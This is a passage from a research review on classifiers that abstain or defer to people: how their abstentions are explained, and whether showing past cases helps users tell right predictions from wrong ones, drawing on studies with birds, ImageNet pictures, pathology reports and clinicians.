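A semifactual should leave out the measurements that caused the abstention. Artelt and Hammer's semifactuals included only 8% to 21% of the noisy measurements, which they take as a sign that the explanations are useful. But short explanations would include few noisy measurements anyway. Three measurements picked at random from the wine data's 13 would include 23% of the noisy ones on average. Artelt and Hammer's three explanations did somewhat better at 14%, assuming that figure counts all three together.

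They also point out that semifactuals are open to abuse. A bank could use one honestly, to save an applicant wasted effort, or dishonestly, to suggest that nothing would change the decision. Giving a counterfactual as well would make the dishonest use harder.

### Logical explanations for linear models

Counterfactuals and semifactuals each describe one altered instance and guarantee nothing about others. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) instead explains an abstention by finding the smallest set of measurements that would keep the classifier abstaining whatever values the other measurements took. Soria and colleagues applied the same standard of sufficiency to prototype networks.

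The method works for linear models, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and abstain when the total lies between two thresholds. Suppose a tumour's score is

4 × size + texture + edge − 2.5

where each measurement runs from 0 to 1. The classifier answers "malignant" above 0.8 and "benign" below −0.8. A tumour of size 1 scores at least 1.5 whatever its texture and edge, so its size alone explains the label "malignant".

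A tumour of size 0.4, with texture and edge both at 0.5, scores 0.1. Its size alone does not explain the abstention, because the other two measurements could move the score from −0.9 to 1.1. Fixing the texture as well narrows the range to between −0.4 and 0.6, so size and texture together are sufficient to explain it.

When there are many measurements, the program gives each one a variable that is 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 if not. A solver then minimises the sum of these variables while keeping both the highest and the lowest possible score between the thresholds. On images of 784 pixels, the solver took 0.17 seconds per abstention, compared with 65 seconds for an earlier method, although in theory such problems can take impractically long to solve.

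The explanations are often too long to read. These are average sizes for five of the ten datasets that Fernandes and Rocha used:

| Dataset | Measurements | Needed to explain a label | Needed to explain an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Sonar echoes | 60 | 42.3 | 39.3 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 784 | 253.2 | 533.0 |

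Abstentions needed longer explanations than labels on seven of the ten datasets. The likely reason, according to Fernandes and Rocha, is that a label requires the score to stay on one side of one threshold, while an abstention requires it to stay between two. The Pima and digit averages are based on only three abstentions each. The explanation for one of the digits consists of 417 pixels, some outside the pen stroke. It correctly describes what the model computed, but no one could use it to decide whether the digit was a 3 or an 8.

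One result is hard to reconcile with the guarantee that the explanations of abstention are the smallest possible. On a heart disease dataset, they averaged 6.84 measurements, while the earlier method's averaged 6.61. This should be impossible if both methods explained the same patients correctly.

### Rules that keep track of missing evidence

A rule such as "if the tumour is large and its edge is ragged, it is probably malignant" is easy to read, but it doesn't show how well it fits the instance. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) adds this information with FERL, a method that learns a tree of rules that can apply partially, with a strength between 0 and 1. FERL divides a rule's strength among the classes in proportion to the training examples the rule covers, and counts whatever is left over as ignorance.

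FERL rules out a class only if that class's share is below the leading class's share by more than the ignorance. If it can't rule out any class, it abstains. The next table applies this test to the three tumours from the opening example, with invented strengths and one rule per tumour.

| | Strength of the rule | Malignant | Benign | Ignorance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour A, all cases malignant | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 | Malignant |
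| Tumour B, 60% malignant | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 | Malignant |
| Tumour C, all cases malignant | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 | Abstain |

FERL withholds the label for tumour C because the ignorance is 0.9. It labels tumour B despite the mixed evidence, because the rule fits well. It would abstain on B only if the malignant share were below about 56%. A hospital that wanted ambiguous tumours referred would need a further check.

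FERL can also identify what is unusual about an instance. If a measurement lies well outside the range in a rule's training examples, the rule loses strength and stops applying, and the program can identify that measurement as the cause. For measurements that a rule doesn't mention, the program stores the typical values among the examples the rule covers, then reports which of the instance's values differ most from them.

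Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FERL on 30 tabular datasets. When forced to answer, its largest version labelled 83.2% of instances correctly, more than any other rule learner they tried. A random forest, which is much harder to interpret, labelled 86.6% correctly. To test FERL on unfamiliar instances, they left one class out of training. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar instances, FERL rejected 36.5% of those from the missing class, while a method based on distance to the nearest neighbours rejected 31.3%.

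FERL also works on pictures if another network first converts them into lists of human-named attributes, such as wing colour. On animal photographs, FERL rejected 57.2% of those from unseen classes, slightly more than nearest-neighbour distance did. On birds, it rejected only 10.2%, while nearest-neighbour distance rejected 13.6%. These experiments measure how often FERL detects an unseen class, not whether it identifies the right attributes.

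### Words that lead to abstention

Schuster distinguishes "attached" abstention, where a separate step accepts or rejects the prediction, from "merged" abstention, where the classifier learns "abstain" as one more possible output. Merged abstention is easier to explain in practice, because any tool that explains why a classifier chose a label can also explain why it abstained.

In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) used this approach on cancer pathology reports. They trained a network on reports from the Louisiana and Kentucky cancer registries to identify, among other things, the organ where a cancer began. An otherwise identical network that couldn't abstain got 92.0% of the organs right. The abstaining network withheld 24.5% of its answers and got 98.8% of the rest right.

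They used LIME to explain individual decisions. LIME hides random sets of words and records how the network's output changes, and it needed 100,000 altered copies of each report to give stable results. In one abstained breast cancer report, the words that counted towards abstention included "lymph", "node" and words beginning with "metast". This makes sense, because the registries record where a cancer started, while a report on a metastasis describes a tumour somewhere else.

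Dhaubhadel and colleagues conclude that metastasis, lymph nodes and the mention of several organs all lead to abstention. Their counts support this for metastasis in breast cancer, where words beginning with "metast" counted towards abstention in 71% of the abstained reports in which LIME highlighted them, compared with only 31% for lung cancer and 36% for prostate cancer. The evidence on lymph nodes mostly contradicts their conclusion, since "node" counted towards abstention in less than 10% of the abstained reports in which LIME highlighted it, for all three cancers.

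When Dhaubhadel and colleagues read some of the reports, they found that some had no information about the right answer, others had conflicting information, and others had wrong information. Knowing which problem a report has would be more useful to a registry clerk than a list of words, because a report with no information needs another document, while a conflicting one needs an expert. But LIME does not distinguish between these problems, and the researchers did not count how common each one was.

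### Abstaining only for lack of knowledge

A developer can build a classifier that abstains for only one reason, so that nobody has to work out the reason afterwards. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes one that abstains only when it has too little training data near the instance. It compares its expected loss with that of an ideal classifier that sees the same measurements but knows the true probabilities. The difference is the expected regret, and the classifier abstains when this exceeds a chosen threshold.

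The true probabilities are unknown, so the method considers every model that the training data leave plausible and weights each by how plausible it is. If every error costs the same, then

expected regret = average of each model's highest class probability − highest class probability after averaging the models

Suppose the many past cases near tumour B leave no doubt that 60% of such tumours are malignant. All plausible models agree, and the regret is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The past cases are much farther from tumour C. Models with 70% of the weight give it a 95% probability of being malignant, and the rest give it 5%. The weighted average of these probabilities is 0.68, so the regret is 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27.

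With a cost of 0.1, the classifier labels tumour B and abstains on tumour C. Chow's rule would abstain on B before C, because the chance of error is 40% for B and 32% for C. Abstaining only for lack of knowledge makes sense if the purpose is to choose what data to collect next, or if nobody could do better on tumour B. It would be a poor choice for a hospital that can order a biopsy, because the classifier would label B with a 40% chance of error and no warning.

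Franc and Paplham proved that this rule minimises the expected regret plus the penalty for abstaining. They tested it only on artificial data, where the task was to predict a number from a curve with known noise. The rule had the lowest average regret over 3,000 trials at every size of training set. With little data, it did about as well as a rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge. It did better than that rule as the data grew. For a neural network, a developer would have to approximate the set of plausible models, for example with several separately trained networks, and the result would depend on how well those networks represent the real uncertainty.

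### The missing tests on people

None of these studies measured whether an explanation helps its user. Artelt and colleagues say a proper user study is necessary, and Artelt and Hammer also call for one. Dhaubhadel and colleagues relied on a specialist's judgement to choose which words to analyse, but they did not test whether the explanations helped registry staff work faster or make fewer mistakes.

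If a classifier explains that it abstained because a case was ambiguous, people may disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with the disagreement among people who labelled the same pictures. The correlation was weak, between 0.24 and 0.55, and the classifiers were confident about some pictures that people found ambiguous. A doctor may therefore see nothing borderline in a scan that the classifier calls borderline. The classifier may be wrong, or it may have picked up something the doctor missed, and the doctor cannot tell which from the word "borderline" alone.

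A useful test would show people abstentions with a known cause, such as a deliberately corrupted measurement, and check whether the explanation leads them to repeat the right measurement. The noise experiments already provide suitable examples.

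## Do past cases help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Past cases tend to make people accept more predictions, both right and wrong. In the most encouraging experiment, people judging bird labels rejected more wrong labels when the program also marked which parts of the pictures it had matched, but they rejected more correct labels too. The few trials with doctors do not show that past cases help them catch errors.

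A useful explanation leads people to accept more of the right predictions and refuse more of the wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't test this, and counting their correct decisions can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels 100 tumours and gets 80 right. Doctors who see only the labels accept 64 of the 80 right ones (80%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%). They also refuse the other 10 wrong labels, so 74 of their decisions are correct. When the program also shows past cases, they accept 76 of the right labels (95%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%). Now 80 of their decisions are correct, but they would have done as well by accepting every label. The gap between how often they accept right and wrong labels has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 15, so the cases have made them worse at telling the two apart.

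### Early studies measured how convincing the cases were

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, noted that researchers had rarely studied similar cases as explanations, although explaining predictions this way was supposed to be a strength of case-based reasoning. They built a program that predicts blood-alcohol levels and compared its case-based explanations with rule-based ones. They report that the case-based explanations scored significantly higher on how convincing they were, but a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction does harm. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) later described the advantage as holding only "in some domains".

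*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) evaluated how well case-based explanations give users confidence in a system. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) described a program that advises on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The program shows precedent cases, points out what makes them relevant and gives a confidence estimate for its advice. Walsh and Cunningham hypothesized that people in medicine would accept such programs more readily if they could see the basis for the advice.

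Few researchers tested whether past cases helped users make better decisions. In their survey of twin systems, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five adequate user tests of whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

People like past cases as explanations. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app preferred prototypes to the other kinds of explanation they saw, partly because the prototypes had boxes around the relevant parts of the bird. Their complaints were mostly minor, though one user pointed out that feet distinguish very few species.

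### Prototypes and belief in wrong labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments, each with 50 people recruited online. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's label, and said how confident they were that the label was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

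The table gives results for bird photographs, in per cent. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain with prototypes, while BagNet and GradCAM colour the regions of the photograph that count towards a label. The last column covers only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Right labels believed | Wrong labels believed | Gap | Correct choice among four |
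|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to read evidence as support for what they have already been told. ProtoPNet had the widest gap of the four between how often participants believed right labels and how often they believed wrong ones, so its prototypes did give them some information about whether a label was right, while ProtoTree's gave almost none.

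Every participant in the experiments saw explanations, because the names were hidden and people would otherwise have had nothing to judge by. The experiments therefore can't show that explanations increased belief in wrong labels, only that people who saw explanations still believed most of the wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues also simplified the explanations. For ProtoPNet they showed the matching patches without the scores and weights, and for ProtoTree they asked participants to follow only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores misrepresents how these networks work, and that people's ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The first objection is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified because the full tree, with 511 decision points, overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

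Part of the problem may be that people and networks disagree about which patches look alike, as Hoffmann and colleagues had shown with altered photographs. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of each match, and the ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06).

Even so, participants valued the explanations highly. On average, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points in high-risk uses such as driving.

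### Matching patches with past cases

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether past cases are more useful when the program marks the matching parts. They started with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses embeddings from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and takes a vote among 20 past cases. It compares whole pictures, so the background can cause errors. For example, it labelled a photograph of an ibex against a cloudy sky "parachute" because the nearest past cases were parachutes against similar skies.

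Their two new classifiers take the 50 nearest past cases and re-rank them by comparing patches. As in ProtoPNet, each picture is a grid of 7 by 7 patches with their own embeddings. The first classifier, EMD-Corr, compares every patch of the instance with every patch of the past case, which makes 2,401 pairs. It gives each patch a weight for its importance, then finds the cheapest way to move the weight from the patches of one picture to those of the other. Moving weight between dissimilar patches costs more. The distance between the two pictures is

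distance = Σ dᵢⱼ · fᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of patch i in the instance and patch j in the past case, and fᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. The sum includes only the five pairs with the most weight.

The second classifier, CHM-Corr, first uses a separate network to match each patch of the instance to a patch in the past case, such as one bird's beak to another's. It then discards the unimportant patches and adds up the similarities of the five best remaining pairs. Both classifiers give the most common label among the 20 past cases that rank highest after the comparison. CHM-Corr labelled the ibex correctly because most of the patches it matched were on the animal.

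The program shows up to five past cases from the predicted class, with boxes around the five matching pairs in each. The boxes are faithful in that these pairs decided how the cases ranked, but the display omits the first search and most of the 20 cases used in the vote.

On ordinary pictures, the new classifiers were slightly less accurate than ResNet-50. On the birds, EMD-Corr labelled 85.0% correctly and CHM-Corr 83.3%, compared with 85.8% for ResNet-50. They did better on unusual pictures. On pictures with a sticker designed to make networks label them "toaster", they got 59.4% and 59.9% right, while ResNet-50 got 55.0%. They were also much slower. ResNet-50 labelled 1,000 ImageNet pictures in nine seconds, but re-ranking the past cases for 1,000 pictures took 37 minutes with EMD-Corr and almost three hours with CHM-Corr.

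### How well people judged the labels

In the user study, 354 people judged labels of everyday pictures from ImageNet and 355 judged labels of birds. Participants needed no expertise but had to get a perfect score on a short test. Nguyen and colleagues divided them into six groups of about 60 for each dataset. Everyone saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and answered whether the label was right. One group got no explanation, and another saw past cases from the nearest-neighbour classifier. The other four saw past cases from either EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr, with boxes shown or hidden.

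Each person judged 30 labels. Half of the labels in the study were wrong, so accepting everything would score about 50%. A higher score means people could tell right labels from wrong ones. The table shows percentages, and most of the separate figures for right and wrong labels follow from each group's overall score and acceptance rate.

| What people saw | Birds: right accepted | Birds: wrong refused | Birds: overall | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong refused | ImageNet: overall |
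|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 | 41 | 65.5 | 92 | 71 | 81.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96 | 33 | 64.8 | 95 | 56 | 75.8 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 85 | 50 | 67.6 | 94 | 64 | 78.9 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 93 | 35 | 64.1 | 95 | 60 | 77.7 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86 | 53 | 69.7 | 95 | 60 | 77.2 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 93 | 39 | 65.7 | 97 | 59 | 77.6 |

On the bird images, people who saw plain nearest neighbours accepted nearly all of the right labels and two thirds of the wrong ones. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected more than half of the wrong labels. The fairest test of the boxes is to compare showing and hiding them on the same past cases, because both groups then judge the same classifier. In that comparison, the boxes raised the overall score by 4.0 points for CHM-Corr and 3.5 for EMD-Corr, both statistically significant.

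Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The plain nearest neighbours resemble the instance as a whole even when the label is wrong, and they also resemble one another, so they offer little evidence against the label. The boxes sometimes fall on background or on uninformative parts of the bird, which may make people doubt the match. But this doubt also meant that people often refused a correct label when the feature that identifies the species was hidden in the photograph.

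On ImageNet, every group that saw past cases did worse than the group that saw none, and the boxes made no significant difference. For example, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both mislabelled a tow truck as "cab". The people who judged ResNet-50's label saw no past cases, and all of them rejected it. Six people judged EMD-Corr's label with past cases, and three accepted it.

The comparison between classifiers is less reliable than the comparison with hidden boxes, because the classifiers make different mistakes and ResNet-50's may have been easier to spot. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a single classifier, in which nearest neighbours found after the decision did help people.

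A classifier in use would also be right more often than in the study, where half the labels were wrong. Suppose it gets 85% of birds right and people accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the study. They would judge 83 of every 100 labels correctly without an explanation, 81 with CHM-Corr's boxes and 87 with plain nearest neighbours. If they accepted every label, they would be correct on 85. Plain neighbours do best here even though the people who saw them refused the fewest wrong labels. CHM-Corr's boxes would be better than no explanation only if accepting a wrong label were at least 1.8 times as bad as refusing a right one, which is probably the case when a wrong label means a missed cancer but probably not in a bird app.

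### When the program keeps its confident labels

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the program accepted its own label whenever its confidence was above a threshold and people judged only the rest. They did not run a new experiment, but reused the judgements they already had. If the program handles a share s of the pictures, then

team accuracy = s · program's accuracy + (1 − s) · people's accuracy

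On ImageNet with a threshold of 0.45, ResNet-50 kept 88.5% of the pictures and was right on 89.15% of them. People judged 84.62% of the rest correctly, for a team accuracy of 88.63%. The table compares this result with that of a program that works alone and withholds its label below a threshold.

| Classifier | ImageNet: alone | ImageNet: team | Birds: alone | Birds: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no past cases | 86.11 | 88.63 | 87.38 | 87.45 |
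| Nearest neighbours | 85.95 | 87.24 | 87.40 | 86.66 |
| EMD-Corr | 85.91 | 88.02 | 86.88 | 86.86 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36 | 87.89 | 85.48 | 86.25 |

People added 2.11 points on average for everyday objects, which they know well, and 0.02 for birds, which they don't. The best team on both datasets used no past cases. The result supports letting people judge doubtful labels when they know the subject, but gives no reason to show them past cases. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their boxes on the birds averages out in these teams.

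The figures are also rough estimates. They count whether each yes-or-no judgement was right, so rejecting a wrong label counts as a success even though nobody has supplied the correct one. The study also deliberately included many errors, so 90% of the ResNet-50 labels that people judged below the threshold were wrong, whereas the share would be about 63% in the full set of ImageNet pictures. People might do better or worse with fewer wrong labels.

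### Examples can make both good and bad advice more persuasive

Researchers can measure how advice changes people's answers by asking for an answer before and after they see the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, did this with 274 participants, who named the birds in 12 photographs. Everyone had a reference picture of each species. After answering alone, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven of the 12 photographs, about as often as people in pilot tests had been.

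One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw which pixels had contributed to it, a third saw the two most similar training pictures, and a fourth saw those pictures with the important pixels highlighted. Casolin and colleagues used two measures:

good advice taken = switches to a right suggestion / cases where the first answer was wrong and the suggestion right

bad advice resisted = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the suggestion wrong

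They calculated both for each person and averaged the results, which the table gives in per cent.

| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Good advice taken | Bad advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 | 88.8 |
| Important pixels | 61.4 | 65.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
| Two similar cases | 58.1 | 65.4 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.4 | 50.4 | 72.7 |

People who saw similar cases accepted more of the classifier's correct predictions, but also more of its wrong ones. The two effects cancelled out, so accuracy rose by 7.3 points with similar cases and by 7.2 with no explanation.

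The evidence that showing past cases does harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helps. Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw cases and found that these participants resisted significantly less bad advice than the group with no explanation. The participants also took more good advice, but this increase was significant only when the comparison included the group that saw important pixels. The analysis was exploratory, so both results still need to be confirmed in another experiment.

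In a second task, participants had to work out from the explanation alone what the AI had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong but both cases matched it, people who saw the cases guessed it 33.6 points more often than people who saw important pixels. Knowing what a classifier will answer is therefore different from knowing whether the answer is right. The DisParQ study, which asked people to locate prototypes in new pictures, also tested only the first kind of knowledge.

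Expertise does not necessarily protect people from being misled. Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled when the AI named the wrong species and showed examples of that species. An expert can see that the pictures show the species named, and may take this as a sign that the AI is reliable.

Other results conflict. According to Casolin and colleagues, Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice, while Wang and Yin found that explanations based on features, but not examples, helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues that was more favourable to examples. In tests using census records and short biographies, only advice with similar examples improved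 people's performance. But the comparison group had no AI advice, so part of the improvement may have come from the advice itself.

### Why the results differ

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to predict when an explanation can help, treating it as information that could improve a decision. The method first calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with all the information in the instance than by making the same decision every time. It then calculates how much of that improvement people already achieve on their own. An explanation can add at most the remainder.

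An explanation is provably worthless to an ideal decision-maker who can already see the picture and the prediction, because the program computed the explanation from those two things. It can only help people who miss some of the information in the picture. An ideal decision-maker also knows in advance how pictures relate to labels. Most people don't, so a past case with a confirmed label can teach them what a class looks like.

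Suppose a doctor classifies 80 of 100 tumours correctly. If the majority of the past cases always agrees with her, the cases are also right about 80 tumours but can't improve her decisions. Suppose instead that the past cases all contradict her on eight tumours and are right about six of them. If she changed her mind each time, she would correct six mistakes and make two new ones, so she would classify 84 tumours correctly. The cases can improve her decisions only where they disagree with her, and only if she notices the disagreement and acts on it.

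Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two earlier studies. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they could barely do by themselves. Seeing two similar reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations in this study did not include similar cases, and none improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point. They gave people almost no information they didn't already have.

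This supports the idea that examples help when they supply something a person lacks. But on the hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, almost as much as the examples did. Random highlighting contains no information about deception, so some of the examples' benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading.

Guo and colleagues also simulated the decision whether to order a biopsy based on chest X-rays. Similar past cases contained more information about the right decision than feature-importance scores from two standard methods. But the cases added very little to the information already in the simulated doctors' decisions, which the researchers derived from real radiology reports.

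The idea fits most of the bird and ImageNet results. Most people can recognise everyday objects, so they learned little from past cases from ImageNet. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, everyone already had a picture of each species, so two more could add little. But Nguyen and colleagues also showed everyone, including the group with no explanation, six pictures of the predicted species, and the boxes still helped. Those participants probably lacked guidance on where to look.

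Whether people catch wrong predictions also depends on how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people accept wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also made them accept wrong advice less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

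They did not test past cases, but the argument applies to them. Comparing two whole photographs of similar birds may be as hard as identifying the bird, whereas comparing two marked beaks is easier. ProtoPNet's explanations seem to be among the harder ones to check. Kim and colleagues' participants took an average of 13.6 minutes to complete a study using them, compared with about seven for heatmaps.

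Past cases are therefore most likely to help people who don't know the classes well but can compare details once they know where to look. They are least likely to help when people already recognise the classes, or when the cases resemble the instance mainly in ways unrelated to the label.

The choice of cases probably matters too. Nguyen and colleagues showed past cases only from the predicted class, so people never saw the cases that had voted against the label. For tumour B, whose five neighbours split 3–2, such a display would show the three malignant scans but not the two benign ones. A doctor could tell from the confidence score that the vote was close, but she would have no benign scan to compare. Showing the nearest cases from both classes would let her compare the tumour with each, though it might also make her doubt more correct labels.

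### Trials with doctors

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises the most relevant trial, by Prinster and colleagues (2024). Radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the individual image were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's recommendations than those who saw explanations based on prototypes. This counts against using prototypes instead of highlighting features, but the summary does not include a comparison of either with no explanation. An earlier clinical study by Du and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues cite, found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted a recommendation.

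Studies of other kinds of explanation give little reason to expect better results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

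Studies disagree about how a person's experience changes the effect of explanations. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from them. But in skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. These results could both be true if explanations make less experienced people follow advice more often, because the effect then depends on how often the advice is right. In Morrison and colleagues' study, however, examples misled the bird experts instead.

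Many trials are too small to answer this question. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), an interpretable aid raised diagnostic accuracy by 10 points among eight clinicians in a kidney department. With so few people, the difference was far from statistically significant.

Doctors seem to find past cases a natural way to explain a diagnosis. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts who wrote their own explanations often described a patient as a good prototype of the disease, sometimes adding a list of symptoms or reasons to exclude other diagnoses. They also objected to seeing the same types of argument for every patient, because they expected explanations to vary with how complex or ambiguous the case was. A program could meet this objection by showing one or two cases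 for a clear tumour and cases from both classes for an ambiguous one.

Because user studies are expensive and hard to reproduce, Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could stand in for participants. They gave 14 models an adapted version of a task with census records from Valerie Chen and colleagues. Every model's ranking of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but a random ranking would also do so half the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests to complement human studies. A developer could use them to choose which displays of past cases to try first on doctors.

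## What happens to the instances on which the classifier abstains?

A person, another model or a further test has to handle the instances on which the classifier abstains. Abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if whatever takes over makes fewer errors on those instances than the classifier would have. This is hard because a classifier tends to abstain on instances that people also find difficult.

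### Total error after deferral

The total error, like the team accuracy in the previous section, is an average of the classifier's error rate and the person's, weighted by the share of instances each one labels.

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of tumours with a selective risk of 5%, and a doctor mislabels 30% of the rest. The total error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 10%. Of every 100 tumours, the classifier mislabels 4 and the doctor 6.

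The classifier used at the start to illustrate coverage and selective risk had the same figures, and it would have mislabelled 10 of 100 tumours if it had labelled them all. The doctor's work on 20 tumours has therefore not reduced the total error. If she got 15% of them wrong, the total error would fall to 7%. If she got 40% wrong, it would rise to 12%, and the hospital would make fewer errors with abstention switched off.

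The doctor's error rate on all tumours is a poor guide to her error rate on the deferred ones, because those are harder than average. If she normally gets 10% wrong, a hospital might expect a total error of 6%, which is probably too low.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured how hard deferred instances are for people. Their classifier decides whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contains an animal, and it defers about 1% of the photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers then showed deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. When people didn't see the classifier's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had labelled wrongly, no better than guessing.

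The study deliberately used equal numbers of both. With the mix that the classifier actually deferred, people would have been right about 60% of the time, roughly two points more often than the classifier. Deferring 1% of the photographs to them would therefore add about 0.02 points to overall accuracy. Experts might do better, but people also added almost nothing to the human–AI team for birds in the previous section.

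Deferral can still save a lot of work if people would otherwise have to label everything. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302 hours is based on ten seconds per photograph. But they also estimate that an easy photograph takes only one second, which would reduce the total to about 33 hours and the saving to about 30 hours a month.

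### How people respond to an abstention

Many evaluations of deferral estimate a person's error rate from decisions made without any AI. This assumes that people who know a classifier has abstained decide as they would without one.

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. The phrases came from people describing what they wanted to buy, so the researchers knew the right answers. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as one that asked for quality regardless of brand. A simulated program gave everyone correct suggestions on the clear phrases. On the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another none, and a third wrong ones. The ratings in the table are out of 7.

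| Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | Correct answers on them | Rated performance | Rated competence | Rated trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Correct suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 7 points compared with no suggestion, but this gain was not statistically significant. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points. With effects of this size, showing a doubtful suggestion raises accuracy on average only if the suggestion is right more than 79% of the time. Although wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, 56% of the participants in the group that saw them said that the suggestions had not influenced them.

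The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining need not damage a program's credibility. But people who saw ten wrong suggestions rated the program as highly as anyone else, so the ratings may mainly show that participants could not tell how good it was. With about 36 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference.

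The simulated program was also unrealistically good at abstaining. It was never wrong on a clear phrase and withheld its suggestion on exactly the phrases that people found ambiguous. A real classifier sometimes abstains on an instance that looks obvious to its user, which could harm its reputation more than abstaining on an ambiguous one. Papenmeier and colleagues leave that question to later work.

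Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people about a deferred photograph. With no information about the classifier, participants were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that it had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. Showing them the classifier's answer alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. So the answer would have to be right at least 63% of the time to be worth showing, and on deferred photographs it was right less often.

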